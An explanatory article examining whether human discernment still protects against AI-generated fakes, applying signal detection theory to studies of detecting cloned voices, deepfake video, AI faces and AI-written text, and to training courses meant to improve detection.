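# Human discernment as a defence when people can no longer detect AI output

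## What it means to rely on human discernment

Human discernment, as a protection against deception, is a person's ability to judge whether a message, picture, voice or argument is true or false, real or synthetic, sound or flawed. Media-literacy lessons are meant to strengthen it, scam warnings depend on it, and employers rely on it whenever someone signs off work that a machine has done. It differs from blanket suspicion, which applies equally to good and bad items. Generative AI weakens this protection by producing text, faces and voices that many people cannot tell from human ones. The same problem arises in scalable oversight, the family of proposals for having people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

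One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, California, and said he had her daughter. She then heard what she took to be her daughter's voice, crying and apologising. According to *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging (Del Mastro, 2026), the man spoke of a drug cartel and demanded $20,000. He kept her on the line for five and a half hours while she and her husband drove between shops, wiring a total of $5,400 to Mexico. About four hours in, the voice came on again to say sorry. The man finally said he had released the daughter outside a Walmart, but nobody was there, so Del Mastro rang her daughter and found that she was at work.

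Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, reported the cloned voice as a fact, while CNN's Duffy, in *AI ‘voice cloning’ scams are on the rise*, wrote only that Del Mastro suspects AI. Neither article offers technical evidence about the audio. Calls of this type also make up a small part of recorded losses. "Distress scams" with cloned voices accounted for a little over $5 million of the $893 million Americans lost to AI-related scams in 2025, according to the FBI figures in SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025*.

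### Four judgements that come apart

A listener in Del Mastro's place could try to judge origin (whether software made the voice), truth (whether anybody has kidnapped the daughter) or intent (whether the caller is trying to manipulate the listener). For a piece of work, such as a translation, a computer program or a proof, a person could also try to judge correctness (whether the work is right).

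Whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a poor guide to whether it is true. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) therefore had readers rate each news item on two separate scales, one from machine to human and the other from fake to legitimate, because a single "real or fake" question would count a machine's paraphrase of a true story as misinformation. A news item can also be false even though a person wrote it.

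Origin is also a poor guide to intent. Someone who has lost her speech to illness might ring her mother using a synthetic copy of her old voice, without deceiving anyone. If Del Mastro's caller had hired an actress, the call would have been entirely human and just as fraudulent. Whether a statement is true doesn't settle the speaker's intent either. A salesman can manipulate a customer by offering a genuine discount and leaving out the fee, and an honest friend can pass on a false rumour.

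Correctness matters most when people already know that the output came from AI. In the experiment behind *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that a generative AI system had extracted from science news, such as where a study took place or what it mainly found. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong by design. Knowing that AI had produced all of them did not help participants find the wrong ones. Correctness can also differ from truth, since a proof may reach a true theorem through an invalid step.

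A good score on one of these judgements is therefore weak evidence that a person will do well on the others. Learning to spot synthetic portraits, for example, does not teach someone to spot false captions.

### Inspection and outside checks

Inspection means judging an item by its content and appearance alone. Del Mastro inspected the call when she listened to the sobbing and recognised her daughter. An outside check means judging the item by something else, such as its source, a digital signature, a call back, or a program that verifies each step of a proof. She made an outside check when she dialled her daughter's number, which settled the matter at once.

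The advice experts gave Duffy combines inspection with outside checks. Duffy reports that odd pauses and wavering pitch used to give away a cloned voice but may no longer be present. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid suggests paying attention instead to warning signs in the request, such as a deadline, a demand for secrecy, or an unusual way of moving money. This is still inspection, but the listener is judging the caller's intent rather than the origin of the voice. Calling the relative on another line and asking for a family code word are outside checks.

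The two methods differ in who controls the evidence. Whoever makes an item controls everything a person can inspect in it, and can keep improving it until the giveaways disappear. The caller could not control what Del Mastro's daughter would say when she answered her own phone. But he tried to stop Del Mastro from calling it by telling her that if they lost touch, she would not see her daughter again. Outside checks can also fail, because fraudsters can fake some of the information they rely on, such as a familiar number on the screen.

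### Detectable by whom?

How detectable AI output is depends on who is judging it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave the same 60 articles, half of them by the 2024 model GPT-4o, to people with different habits. Those who never used language models for writing flagged 56.7 per cent of the AI articles and about 52 per cent of the human ones, which is close to chance. Five people who used the models heavily for writing flagged 92.7 per cent of the AI articles and about 4 per cent of the human ones. The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overuse.

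People's ability to detect AI-made portraits varies with age. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* that people in their twenties sorted real from AI-made portraits with about 88 per cent accuracy, compared with about 66 per cent for people in their sixties. The accuracy of 19 AI models on the same pool of portraits ranged from 58 to 93 per cent.

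Tools can greatly widen the gap between people who can detect AI text and people who can't. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an ideal watermark that lets anyone with the secret key establish that the text came from the model, while nobody without the key can detect the mark. The company that holds the key could then identify a paragraph as AI output even if its reader could not. Reading a watermark counts as an outside check, because the key is information that the text does not contain.

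### Separating skill from suspicion

Counting the fakes a person catches is a bad way to measure discernment, since anyone can catch them all by calling everything fake. Signal detection theory solves this problem. It has roots in nineteenth-century experiments on perception, and Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces its modern form to work in statistics and the psychology of the senses in the early 1950s.

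Suppose someone sorts messages into "fake" and "real". Calling a fake message fake is a hit, and calling it real is a miss. Calling a real message fake is a false alarm, and calling it real is a correct rejection. Two numbers describe the whole performance. The hit rate H is the share of fake messages the person calls fake, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of real messages the person calls fake.

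Signal detection theory assumes that each message leaves an impression of fakeness of some strength. Fakes leave stronger impressions on average, but some real messages look suspicious and some fakes look legitimate. The real messages form one bell curve along a scale of fakeness, and the fakes form another, further to the right and partly overlapping it. The person picks a point on the scale, called the criterion, and judges everything above it to be fake. Lowering the criterion catches more fakes but also flags more real messages. To catch more fakes without flagging more real messages, the person has to perceive a greater difference between the two kinds, which reduces the overlap between the curves.

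Discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and its symbol is d′ ("d-prime"). Response bias is the distance of the criterion from the neutral point midway between them, and its symbol is c. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that a person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A c of 0 means that they favour neither answer, a negative c that they lean towards "fake", and a positive c that they lean towards "real". Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) had a positive bias of this type, tending to answer that a human had made the social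 media posts they saw.

Wixted gives an example of how plain accuracy can mislead. Two people take a memory test in which they must tell faces they have studied from new ones. One correctly recognises 84 per cent of the old faces and mistakes 16 per cent of the new ones for old. The other correctly recognises 98 per cent of the old faces but mistakes half of the new ones for old. Both people have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in how readily they answer "old", but their average scores of 84 and 74 per cent correct could be mistaken for a clear difference in memory.

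The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from one end of the scale to the other. Someone with no discrimination gets a straight diagonal, because hit and false-alarm rates rise equally. Better discrimination bows the curve towards the top left corner, where all the fakes are caught and no real item is flagged. A change of bias only moves the person along the curve.

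The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the ROC curve as one number, from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is how often a person would pick out the fake when shown one fake and one real item side by side. Researchers can draw the curve from ratings by treating each step of a seven-point scale as a separate criterion. The AUC needs weaker assumptions than d′, which requires two normal distributions of equal width.

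### A course that seems to work

Imagine a course on spotting fake messages. Before and after it, the trainees judge 200 fake messages and 200 real ones.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, of 200 | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) |
| Real messages flagged as fake, of 200 | 60 (30%) | 105 (52.5%) |
| Correct answers, of 400 | 260 (65%) | 255 (64%) |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 |
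| c | +0.14 | −0.45 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |

An organiser who tested the trainees only on fakes would accurately report that they now catch a third more, even though they are no better at telling fake from real. The trainees have shifted their criterion and now distrust more of everything, including what is real. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the share of fakes caught is only half the information needed to judge such a course. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake.

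Real observers can favour one answer far more than these trainees do. One AI model in the portrait study, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 96 per cent of the AI-made faces but also called 68 per cent of the real photographs AI. A related problem affects Loth and colleagues' finding in *Can Humans Tell?* that people who called themselves familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately. About 98 per cent of the texts came from machines, so simply being readier to answer "machine" would have raised a person's accuracy.

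Training can also improve discrimination. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts studied 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could easily have taught them to answer "AI" more often. But their d′ rose by 0.36, with no statistically significant shift in the criterion. The course taught five categories of visual flaw, and the images still had visible flaws.

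Results for news are in dispute. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-analysed five studies of two online games that teach players the tricks of misinformation. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players became no better at telling true news from fake, and they answered "false" more often to all news. Stafford describes the reply from the games' defenders, an analysis of 33 experiments in which discrimination did improve.

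### The argument from undetectable output

Loth and colleagues conclude from their experiment that "user-side detection is not a viable defense". Spelled out and applied to discernment generally, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The defence works by helping people sort items by inspection.
2. Past detectability, inspection gives them no usable cue.
3. Without a usable cue, training can change response bias but not discrimination.
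4. So the defence stops protecting.

Premise 1 is false for any defence that works by getting people to check with an outside source. If a lesson had led Del Mastro to ring her daughter in the first few minutes, it would have saved the whole $5,400, even if she had become no better at recognising cloned voices.

Premise 2 is false if a different observer can still find a clue, or if a different part of the item still contains one. For example, a voice may sound flawless, but the script may still raise suspicion by pressing the listener to act quickly and tell no one.

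Premise 3 depends on what "no usable cue" means. If it means that nothing in the items differs between fake and real, the premise is true by arithmetic. The two bell curves coincide, so the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate at any criterion, and a course that raises hits from 60 to 80 per cent must do the same to false alarms. But if the phrase means only that untrained people find no cue, the premise is false whenever somebody can teach them one. In the study by Russell and colleagues, inexperienced readers had a d′ of about 0.1 on articles that heavy users sorted with a d′ above 3, so the articles did contain cues. Tests on untrained people can therefore establish only the weaker reading, and the argument depends on the stronger one. However, those heavy users had picked up their skill through regular work with the models, and a short course may not be able to teach it.

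The conclusion can fail even if all three premises hold, because suspicion alone sometimes protects people. A family that treats every ransom call as fake will never pay a false one, but it will also ignore a real one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does and on the base rate, the share of such calls that are fake. Blanket suspicion looks worse for news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting sound evidence for COVID-19 vaccines does more harm than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

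## How well people detect AI-made media and text

Premise 2 of that argument is that once people can no longer detect AI output, inspecting it gives them no usable cue. Experiments can test this directly. *As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers in which a total of 86,155 people tried to recognise AI-made recordings, pictures and texts. Average accuracy was 55.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

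| Medium | Results pooled | Average accuracy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Diel and colleagues use "at chance" to mean that the interval for each medium, the range of averages compatible with the data, includes 50 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with either guessing or some skill. The audio interval runs from well below 50 per cent to 83 per cent. With this many participants, luck is unlikely to explain such wide intervals. The studies' results probably differed, as expected when each study used different fakes and different people.

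The same analysis puts the chance of detecting a deepfake at 39 per cent, which would be worse than guessing. This figure deserves less weight because Diel and colleagues derive it from an odds ratio, which compares two sets of odds and does not by itself give a probability.

With more results on a single medium, nearly the same average can support the opposite conclusion. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 51 experiments on still faces and found an average accuracy of 56.1 per cent. They concluded that people do better than chance, because their estimate was precise enough to rule out 50 per cent. For someone who favours neither answer, 56 per cent accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3, which is little help when judging one photograph.

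Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a similar picture. The main review of it, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), collected 30 studies. In 17 of them the researchers doubted that people could do better than chance, and in six they concluded that people could. The review has weaknesses, since Ramos judged the studies too different to pool and screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results.

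The bigger problem is that Ramos calculated the intervals for the accuracy figures from the number of raters, as if each rater had given a single answer. This discards most of the evidence, and only 8 of 34 estimates came out clearly above chance (50 per cent). In one study, two people who assess applicants for a physical therapy degree recognised AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. With a sample size of two, even a perfect score has an interval reaching down to about 34 per cent, so their result does not count as better than guessing. Their accuracy does show that the statements contained cues, although two raters are too few to show what most admissions staff can do. The review's one perfect score is weaker evidence because it comes from two poets who both recognised an AI-written poem, possibly by luck.

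In Ramos's count by medium, text was the hardest to detect and voice the easiest, as in the older pooled results. Detection was above chance in all three voice results, three of the seven image results and two of the 24 text results.

### Video

In January 2026, the company Runway published a test of whether people could recognise videos made by Gen-4.5, a generator it sells. According to Runway's *The Turing Reel*, 1,043 people each watched ten real and ten generated clips, all five seconds long. Gen-4.5 made each generated clip from the first frame of a real video. Participants were right 57.1 per cent of the time.

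Runway's headline result is that over 90 per cent of people could not reliably tell the difference, since only 99 participants got at least 15 of the 20 clips right. That is a demanding threshold for such a short test. Someone whose true accuracy is 65 per cent would miss it about three times in four. If everyone had guessed, about 22 people would have passed. If everyone had a true accuracy of 57.1 per cent, about 8 per cent would have passed, which is close to the 9.5 per cent who did. The result is therefore better explained by most people having a little skill than by a tenth having a lot and the rest having none.

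Accuracy was also higher for clips of faces, hands and human actions (58 to 65 per cent) than for clips of animals and architecture (45 to 47 per cent).

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in the subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". DF26 is a collection of 271 real and 2,420 fake clips, each showing one person speaking, as in an interview or official statement. The fakes come from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips from DF26 and two older collections. They caught 52.6 per cent of the DF26 fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes in the older collections.

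The volunteers called 52.6 per cent of the generated DF26 clips fake, compared with 24 per cent of the real ones. If they had seen no difference between the two kinds, those shares would have been about equal. Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6 per cent as barely above chance, but that figure covers only the fakes, so it should be compared with the 24 per cent rather than with 50 per cent. The volunteers' d′ was about 0.8 on DF26 and between 1.1 and 1.4 on the older collections. The newer fakes are clearly harder to detect, but on average people can still tell them from real footage to some extent.

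The average also hides large differences between generators:

| Generator | Starting point | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | Text | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% |
| Wan 2.2 | Real first frame | 33.6% |
| LTX 2.3 | Real first frame | 25.2% |

Premise 2 fits the last row of the table almost perfectly. The volunteers called 25.2 per cent of these clips fake, nearly the same share as for real footage, so they seem to have had no visible cue. Three automated detectors could still tell the clips from real footage fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.8, so the clips did differ in ways that people could not see.

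A generator's overall rating is a poor guide to how well it fools people. Grok Imagine had the highest rating of the seven generators on a public leaderboard, but its clips were the easiest to detect. Shykula and colleagues ran the open-source model LTX 2.3 themselves, and each clip took about three minutes on one specialised chip. A deceiver does not need the best-rated generator, and can start from a real photograph of the person they want to fake.

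Viewers do better on some other footage. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) tested 200 people on two collections, one of which consisted of everyday activities filmed on mobile phones. Participants' accuracy on the phone videos was 78.4 per cent. People can therefore sometimes detect deepfakes despite low picture quality, which brought the automated detectors in the same comparison close to chance.

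### Faces

Science News' *AI models spot deepfake images, but people catch fake videos* describes a study by Natalie Ebner, a psychologist at the University of Florida, and her colleagues, which compared people with two algorithms on still faces and on videos of people talking. About 2,200 people rated 200 still faces and did no better than chance, while the algorithms were right about 97 and 79 per cent of the time. On 70 short videos, about 1,900 people were right 63 per cent of the time and the algorithms were near chance. Movement may give people clues that a still picture lacks, but the two tests used different fakes, so the difference may have another cause.

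People can even do worse than chance on faces. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* describes a later experiment by Ebner's group, in which 126 adults aged 18 to 89 rated 80 faces, half of them AI-made. Both younger and older participants rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, an effect researchers call hyperrealism, and it was stronger among the older participants. Ebner attributes it to generated faces resembling an average of many faces, which makes them look familiar and attractive.

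People who consistently find AI faces more real than real ones, an effect called hyperrealism, are responding to an actual cue in the pictures but interpreting it the wrong way round. Training could in principle teach them to distrust an unusually typical face.

Nor do newer generators always make more convincing faces. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, people who saw one picture at a time had these accuracies:

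| Generator | Year of release | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57–58% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70–73% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 88–89% |
| GPT-5's image tool | 2025 | 75–82% |

Guo and colleagues think images from the two newest systems were easier to detect because they often look too polished overall, which an untrained person can notice at a glance. StyleGAN2 instead leaves small local flaws, such as mismatched earrings.

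These results may not hold against someone determined to deceive. Guo and colleagues used the generators' direct outputs and took their real faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A polished look is a good clue for telling a generated face from an ordinary snapshot, but a much weaker one for telling it from a studio portrait on a company website. A deceiver can also ask for a less flattering picture, or generate fifty and keep the most convincing.

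### Voices

Deborah Del Mastro had to judge over the phone whether a voice belonged to a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested a similar judgement in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used the commercial service ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people, then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked, without mentioning AI, whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was a real voice and the other its clone, listeners answered "same person" about 80 per cent of the time. They rarely gave that answer for two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply saying "same" to everything.

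Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-made. They correctly judged 60.8 per cent of the clones and 67.4 per cent of the real voices, which gives a d′ of about 0.7. Their performance was poor but well above guessing. Longer clips and unscripted speech made the task easier, and the average clip lasted only about five seconds.

It is unclear whether a parent would do better or worse than these listeners, who did not know the speakers but took the test in calm conditions. A parent would know their child's voice but might have to judge it while the caller sobs over the phone.

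*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners did not judge AI voices to be human more often than real voices, so cloned voices do not yet show the general hyperrealism seen in AI faces. Listeners still tended to judge clones to be human, and a few clones seemed more real than the voices they copied.

The best evidence on change over time comes from an online game in which players judge whether a clip is real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compared 472 players from 2021 with 1,768 more recent ones, who heard fakes from 138 systems. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) The share of fakes that players caught hardly changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, but their accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent.

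Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have only become more sceptical. But greater scepticism alone would also have raised the catch rate, which instead fell slightly, while d′ dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9. More likely, fakes have become harder to tell from real voices, and growing scepticism has kept the catch rate from falling further. Some of the change could also come from the recordings, because at least some of the real speech in the later game is from a collection published in 2022.

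Players found fakes from commercial services the hardest to detect, catching 61.3 per cent of them. These services are also among the easiest for a fraudster to access.

### Text and conversation

The evidence that people cannot detect AI text at all is weaker than it may seem. Loth and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores that 1,054 people gave to machine-written and human-written news. But the study included very little human writing for comparison and used old models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

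The studies Ramos reviewed cover a wider range of texts and readers, and most still show accuracy near chance. Several involve people who read such material for work, including medical school admissions staff, surgeons who review manuscripts and university lecturers. Average accuracy, weighted by sample size, was 58 per cent on application statements, essays and academic papers. Readers in several of these studies also thought the AI's writing was better. In the clearest exception among the larger studies, 576 Hungarian speakers correctly identified the author of stories in their own language 66 per cent of the time.

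Conversation may give people more chances to detect an AI, because they can ask it questions. In an experiment that Ramos includes, women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that the partner might be a chatbot were 85 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for those who did not. Only 21 people took part, so the true gap could be much smaller, but the conversations evidently contained cues that people missed when they had no reason to look for them.

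### Five readers who were almost never wrong

The strongest evidence against premise 2 for text comes from the five heavy users of language models whom Russell and colleagues recruited. After the first 60 articles, they judged 240 more in four further rounds. Half of the articles in every round were AI-written, and the rounds became harder:

- The second round used a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
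- In the third, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased to hide their origin.
- The fourth used o1-Pro, a reasoning model that came out while the study was under way.
- In the fifth, o1-Pro had instructions to make its writing seem human.

The five readers received no training and no feedback on their mistakes. By majority vote, they misjudged 1 of 300 articles, mistaking an AI-written one for human work.

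The readers looked for overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", predictable structure and vaguely optimistic endings. On the harder articles, they paid more attention to signs of a human author, such as journalists' habit of repeating "says" where a model tends to vary it with "notes" or "explains".

The majority vote was much more reliable than some of the individual readers. One reader caught at least 86 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 per cent of those by o1-Pro and none of the final set. This reader had relied too heavily on informal writing as a sign of a human author. Another did well on GPT-4o but wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human articles in the Claude round as AI-generated. The majority was right because the other readers noticed different things. Someone working alone, without feedback, might not find out that a clue they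 relied on had stopped working.

People who are bad at detecting AI text also would not realise it from how confident they feel. The inexperienced readers in the first round performed close to chance but rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

These results come from five people reading English non-fiction of under 1,000 words, and all the models date from 2024. Text from later models may lack some of the patterns that made the earlier models' text recognisable. But *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that software can still separate AI text from human text well, so the two have not become identical.

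### A community that checks pictures together

On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, people post pictures and videos and others discuss whether they are real. Some posters already know the answer and are testing the community. An automated moderator summarises the community's opinion on these posts after 12 hours, then reveals the answer. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) analysed 285 of these test posts, 119 AI-made and 166 real. The community was right about 72.3 per cent of them.

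The community more often mistook real posts for AI (55 posts) than AI posts for real (24). This bias grew over the year that Elmas studied, with the odds of misjudging a real post rising by about 16 per cent a month. Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy declined, but the paper's own test found no significant overall decline (p = 0.22). The community seems to have become better at catching AI posts at about the same rate as it became worse at recognising real ones. This pattern fits a growing readiness to call posts AI, with little sign of a change in its ability to tell real posts from AI ones.

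Elmas also used language models to classify the reasons people gave in 10,745 comments. About 70 per cent pointed to something visible or audible, such as a distorted hand, an odd background or unnatural movement. Fewer than 4 per cent traced the item to its source. People who cited specific knowledge of AI, such as the typical failures of a named tool, were more likely than average to conclude that an item was real. They may have been correcting other people's false alarms.

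Tracing the source had more influence than its rarity suggests. It appeared in about 21 per cent of the moderator's summaries of the discussions, most of which concerned posts whose authors did not know the answer. In a long thread, one person who finds the original photograph can settle the question for everyone. Because this is an outside check, inspection does not account for all of the community's success in ordinary use. The 285 test posts are a better measure of inspection alone, because the rules forbid revealing the answer, although some commenters may still have looked it up.

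People judging pictures on their own do worse than members of a forum about spotting AI. Elmas describes an online game in which more than 12,500 players made about 287,000 judgements of images and did only modestly better than chance. However, the two groups saw different pictures, and the forum members probably have more practice than most people.

### Where premise 2 holds

Calculating d′ from each group's overall hit and false-alarm rates puts these results on one scale.

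| Items and observers | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent clips that LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame, students (Shykula and colleagues) | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o articles, people who never write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.1 |
| Gen-4.5 clips, general public (Runway) | 56.1% | 42.0% | 0.4 |
| Cloned voices, general public (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
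| Synthetic voices, players of an online game (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Pictures and videos, an online community (Elmas) | 79.8% | 33.1% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o articles, heavy users of AI (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 4.0% | 3.2 |

Taken strictly, premise 2 holds only near the top of this table. It is true for some generators' silent clips and for articles read by people with little experience of AI writing, and it seems to hold for some sets of still faces. It is false for cloned voices in general and for most recent video of people talking, because ordinary people still perceive some difference.

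Experience with language models affects how well people detect AI text, and age affects how well they detect AI portraits. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, people aged 18 to 24 did best with portraits. But neither of the voice studies in the table found that a listener's age made much difference. Ability also varies between people of similar background. One study in Ramos's review tested 250 adults and found that some were consistently better than others at telling real faces from AI ones.

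Most of these experiments probably overestimate people's ability, because participants knew they were looking for fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed or answering the phone usually has no such warning. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that listening tests also overestimate ability because they isolate the voice from the other cues in everyday communication. People's attention also declines over time. Readers in the experiment by Loth and colleagues improved over their first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 they became less accurate and increasingly answered "fake". Few of them read that many, so the exact point of decline is uncertain.

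Other conditions make detection harder in the tests than in daily life. A silent five-second clip gives a viewer little to go on, while a real video call has sound and can last half an hour. People outside the laboratory can also ask a question or wait for a second clip.

Even where people can perceive a difference, it may be too small to be useful. Suppose 1 in 100 of the clips a person sees is AI-made, and the person performs as the student volunteers did overall on DF26. Out of 1,000 clips, they would catch about 5 of the 10 fakes and wrongly flag about 238 real ones, so only about 2 per cent of the clips they flagged would be fake. If 1 in 100 articles were AI-written, and one of the skilled heavy users in the study by Russell and colleagues judged them alone at the group's average accuracy, four of every five articles they flagged would be human-written.

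## Training people to spot fakes

According to premise 3, people who have no usable cue can learn to be more suspicious but cannot learn to tell fake from real. Researchers have tested three main kinds of teaching: lessons on the flaws AI leaves behind, practice with feedback, and general tips on judging news. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed 40 studies from a search that ended in December 2023 and found mixed results for attempts to improve detection. They warn that the results are hard to compare because the studies measured performance differently.

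### Lessons on visible flaws

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people judge 32 faces, half of them AI-made. Midway through, 95 of them took a short lesson on checking the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair for flaws, such as over-smooth skin or glasses that melt into the face. The rest had a coffee break. Half of the AI faces came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model, the type of system behind many current image generators. The trained group's answers changed as follows, with d′ calculated from the group's overall rates:

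| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces called AI | 22.1% | 36.8% |
| StyleGAN2 faces called AI | 25.3% | 63.2% |
| Diffusion faces called AI | 88.7% | 95.0% |
| d′ for StyleGAN2 faces | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| d′ for diffusion faces | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Before the lesson, people could barely tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones. Afterwards they could to some extent, so the lesson had given them a cue they lacked. They also caught more diffusion faces, but only because they now labelled more faces of every kind as AI. The figures for each generator come from only four pictures, but the untrained group saw the same pictures and its results hardly changed. Because the trained group misjudged many more real faces, its overall accuracy after the lesson (71.1 per cent) was not significantly better than the untrained group's (68.3 per cent).

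The course for US intelligence analysts, which raised d′ by 0.36, did not have this side effect. But *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* overstates the gain in accuracy, giving it as 9 percentage points overall and 14 points on real images. One group of analysts judged image set A before the course and set B after it, and their accuracy rose from 72 to 73 per cent. The other group judged set B first, and theirs rose from 68 to 78 per cent. The average gain is between 5 and 6 points. The published 9 points is the difference between the two groups' gains, which mainly reflects set A being easier than set B. The same correction gives a gain of about 3 points on real images and 8 on AI images. The d′ figure is sound because it averages over both orders.

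The seven real photographs in the course had innocent flaws, such as compression marks and poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw does not prove a picture is AI-made. This may have kept them from becoming too suspicious of real pictures. They took the second test straight after the course, on images from the same kinds of generator, so their results do not show whether the skill lasts or carries over to other kinds.

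*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read hints about common flaws, a second saw the same hints with example pictures, and a third played a game of finding the flaws. A fourth judged ten pictures with feedback but no hints, and a fifth read how image generators work. The lessons improved detection of fakes by up to 13 percentage points, with no detected loss of trust in real images. The experiment could have missed a small loss, because it could reliably detect only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation.

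Most of the example pictures in these lessons came from the image generator DALL-E 3. The test also included pictures from Midjourney, another generator, and fakes that had gone viral, so the hints probably helped with more than one generator. However, all of these pictures date from about the same period.

### Practice with feedback

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested a training session of about five minutes that combined examples of flaws with ten practice faces and feedback. The participants were ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. All the AI faces came from StyleGAN3. The trained and untrained participants were different people.

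| | d′ without training | d′ with training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |

A negative d′ means that people called real faces AI more often than they called AI faces AI. Training removed this error in ordinary people, but they then did no better than chance. Their d′ rose by about as much as the analysts' did, yet they gained no useful ability, so a rise in d′ means little unless the starting value is also known.

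Trained participants also leaned less towards answering "real". To rule out this shift as the explanation for their improvement, Gray and colleagues showed other participants a real face and an AI face side by side and asked which was AI. General suspicion cannot help here, because one face is always AI. Ordinary people scored 42 per cent without training and 48 per cent with it, while super-recognisers scored 54 and 64 per cent. Training therefore improved discrimination in both groups, but only trained super-recognisers scored above chance.

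Gray and colleagues did not retest anyone later, but they cite another training method whose large effect lasted at least 20 days. Seabrooke and colleagues tested that method in four experiments with 661 people, using faces from the older StyleGAN2 (*Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, 2024).

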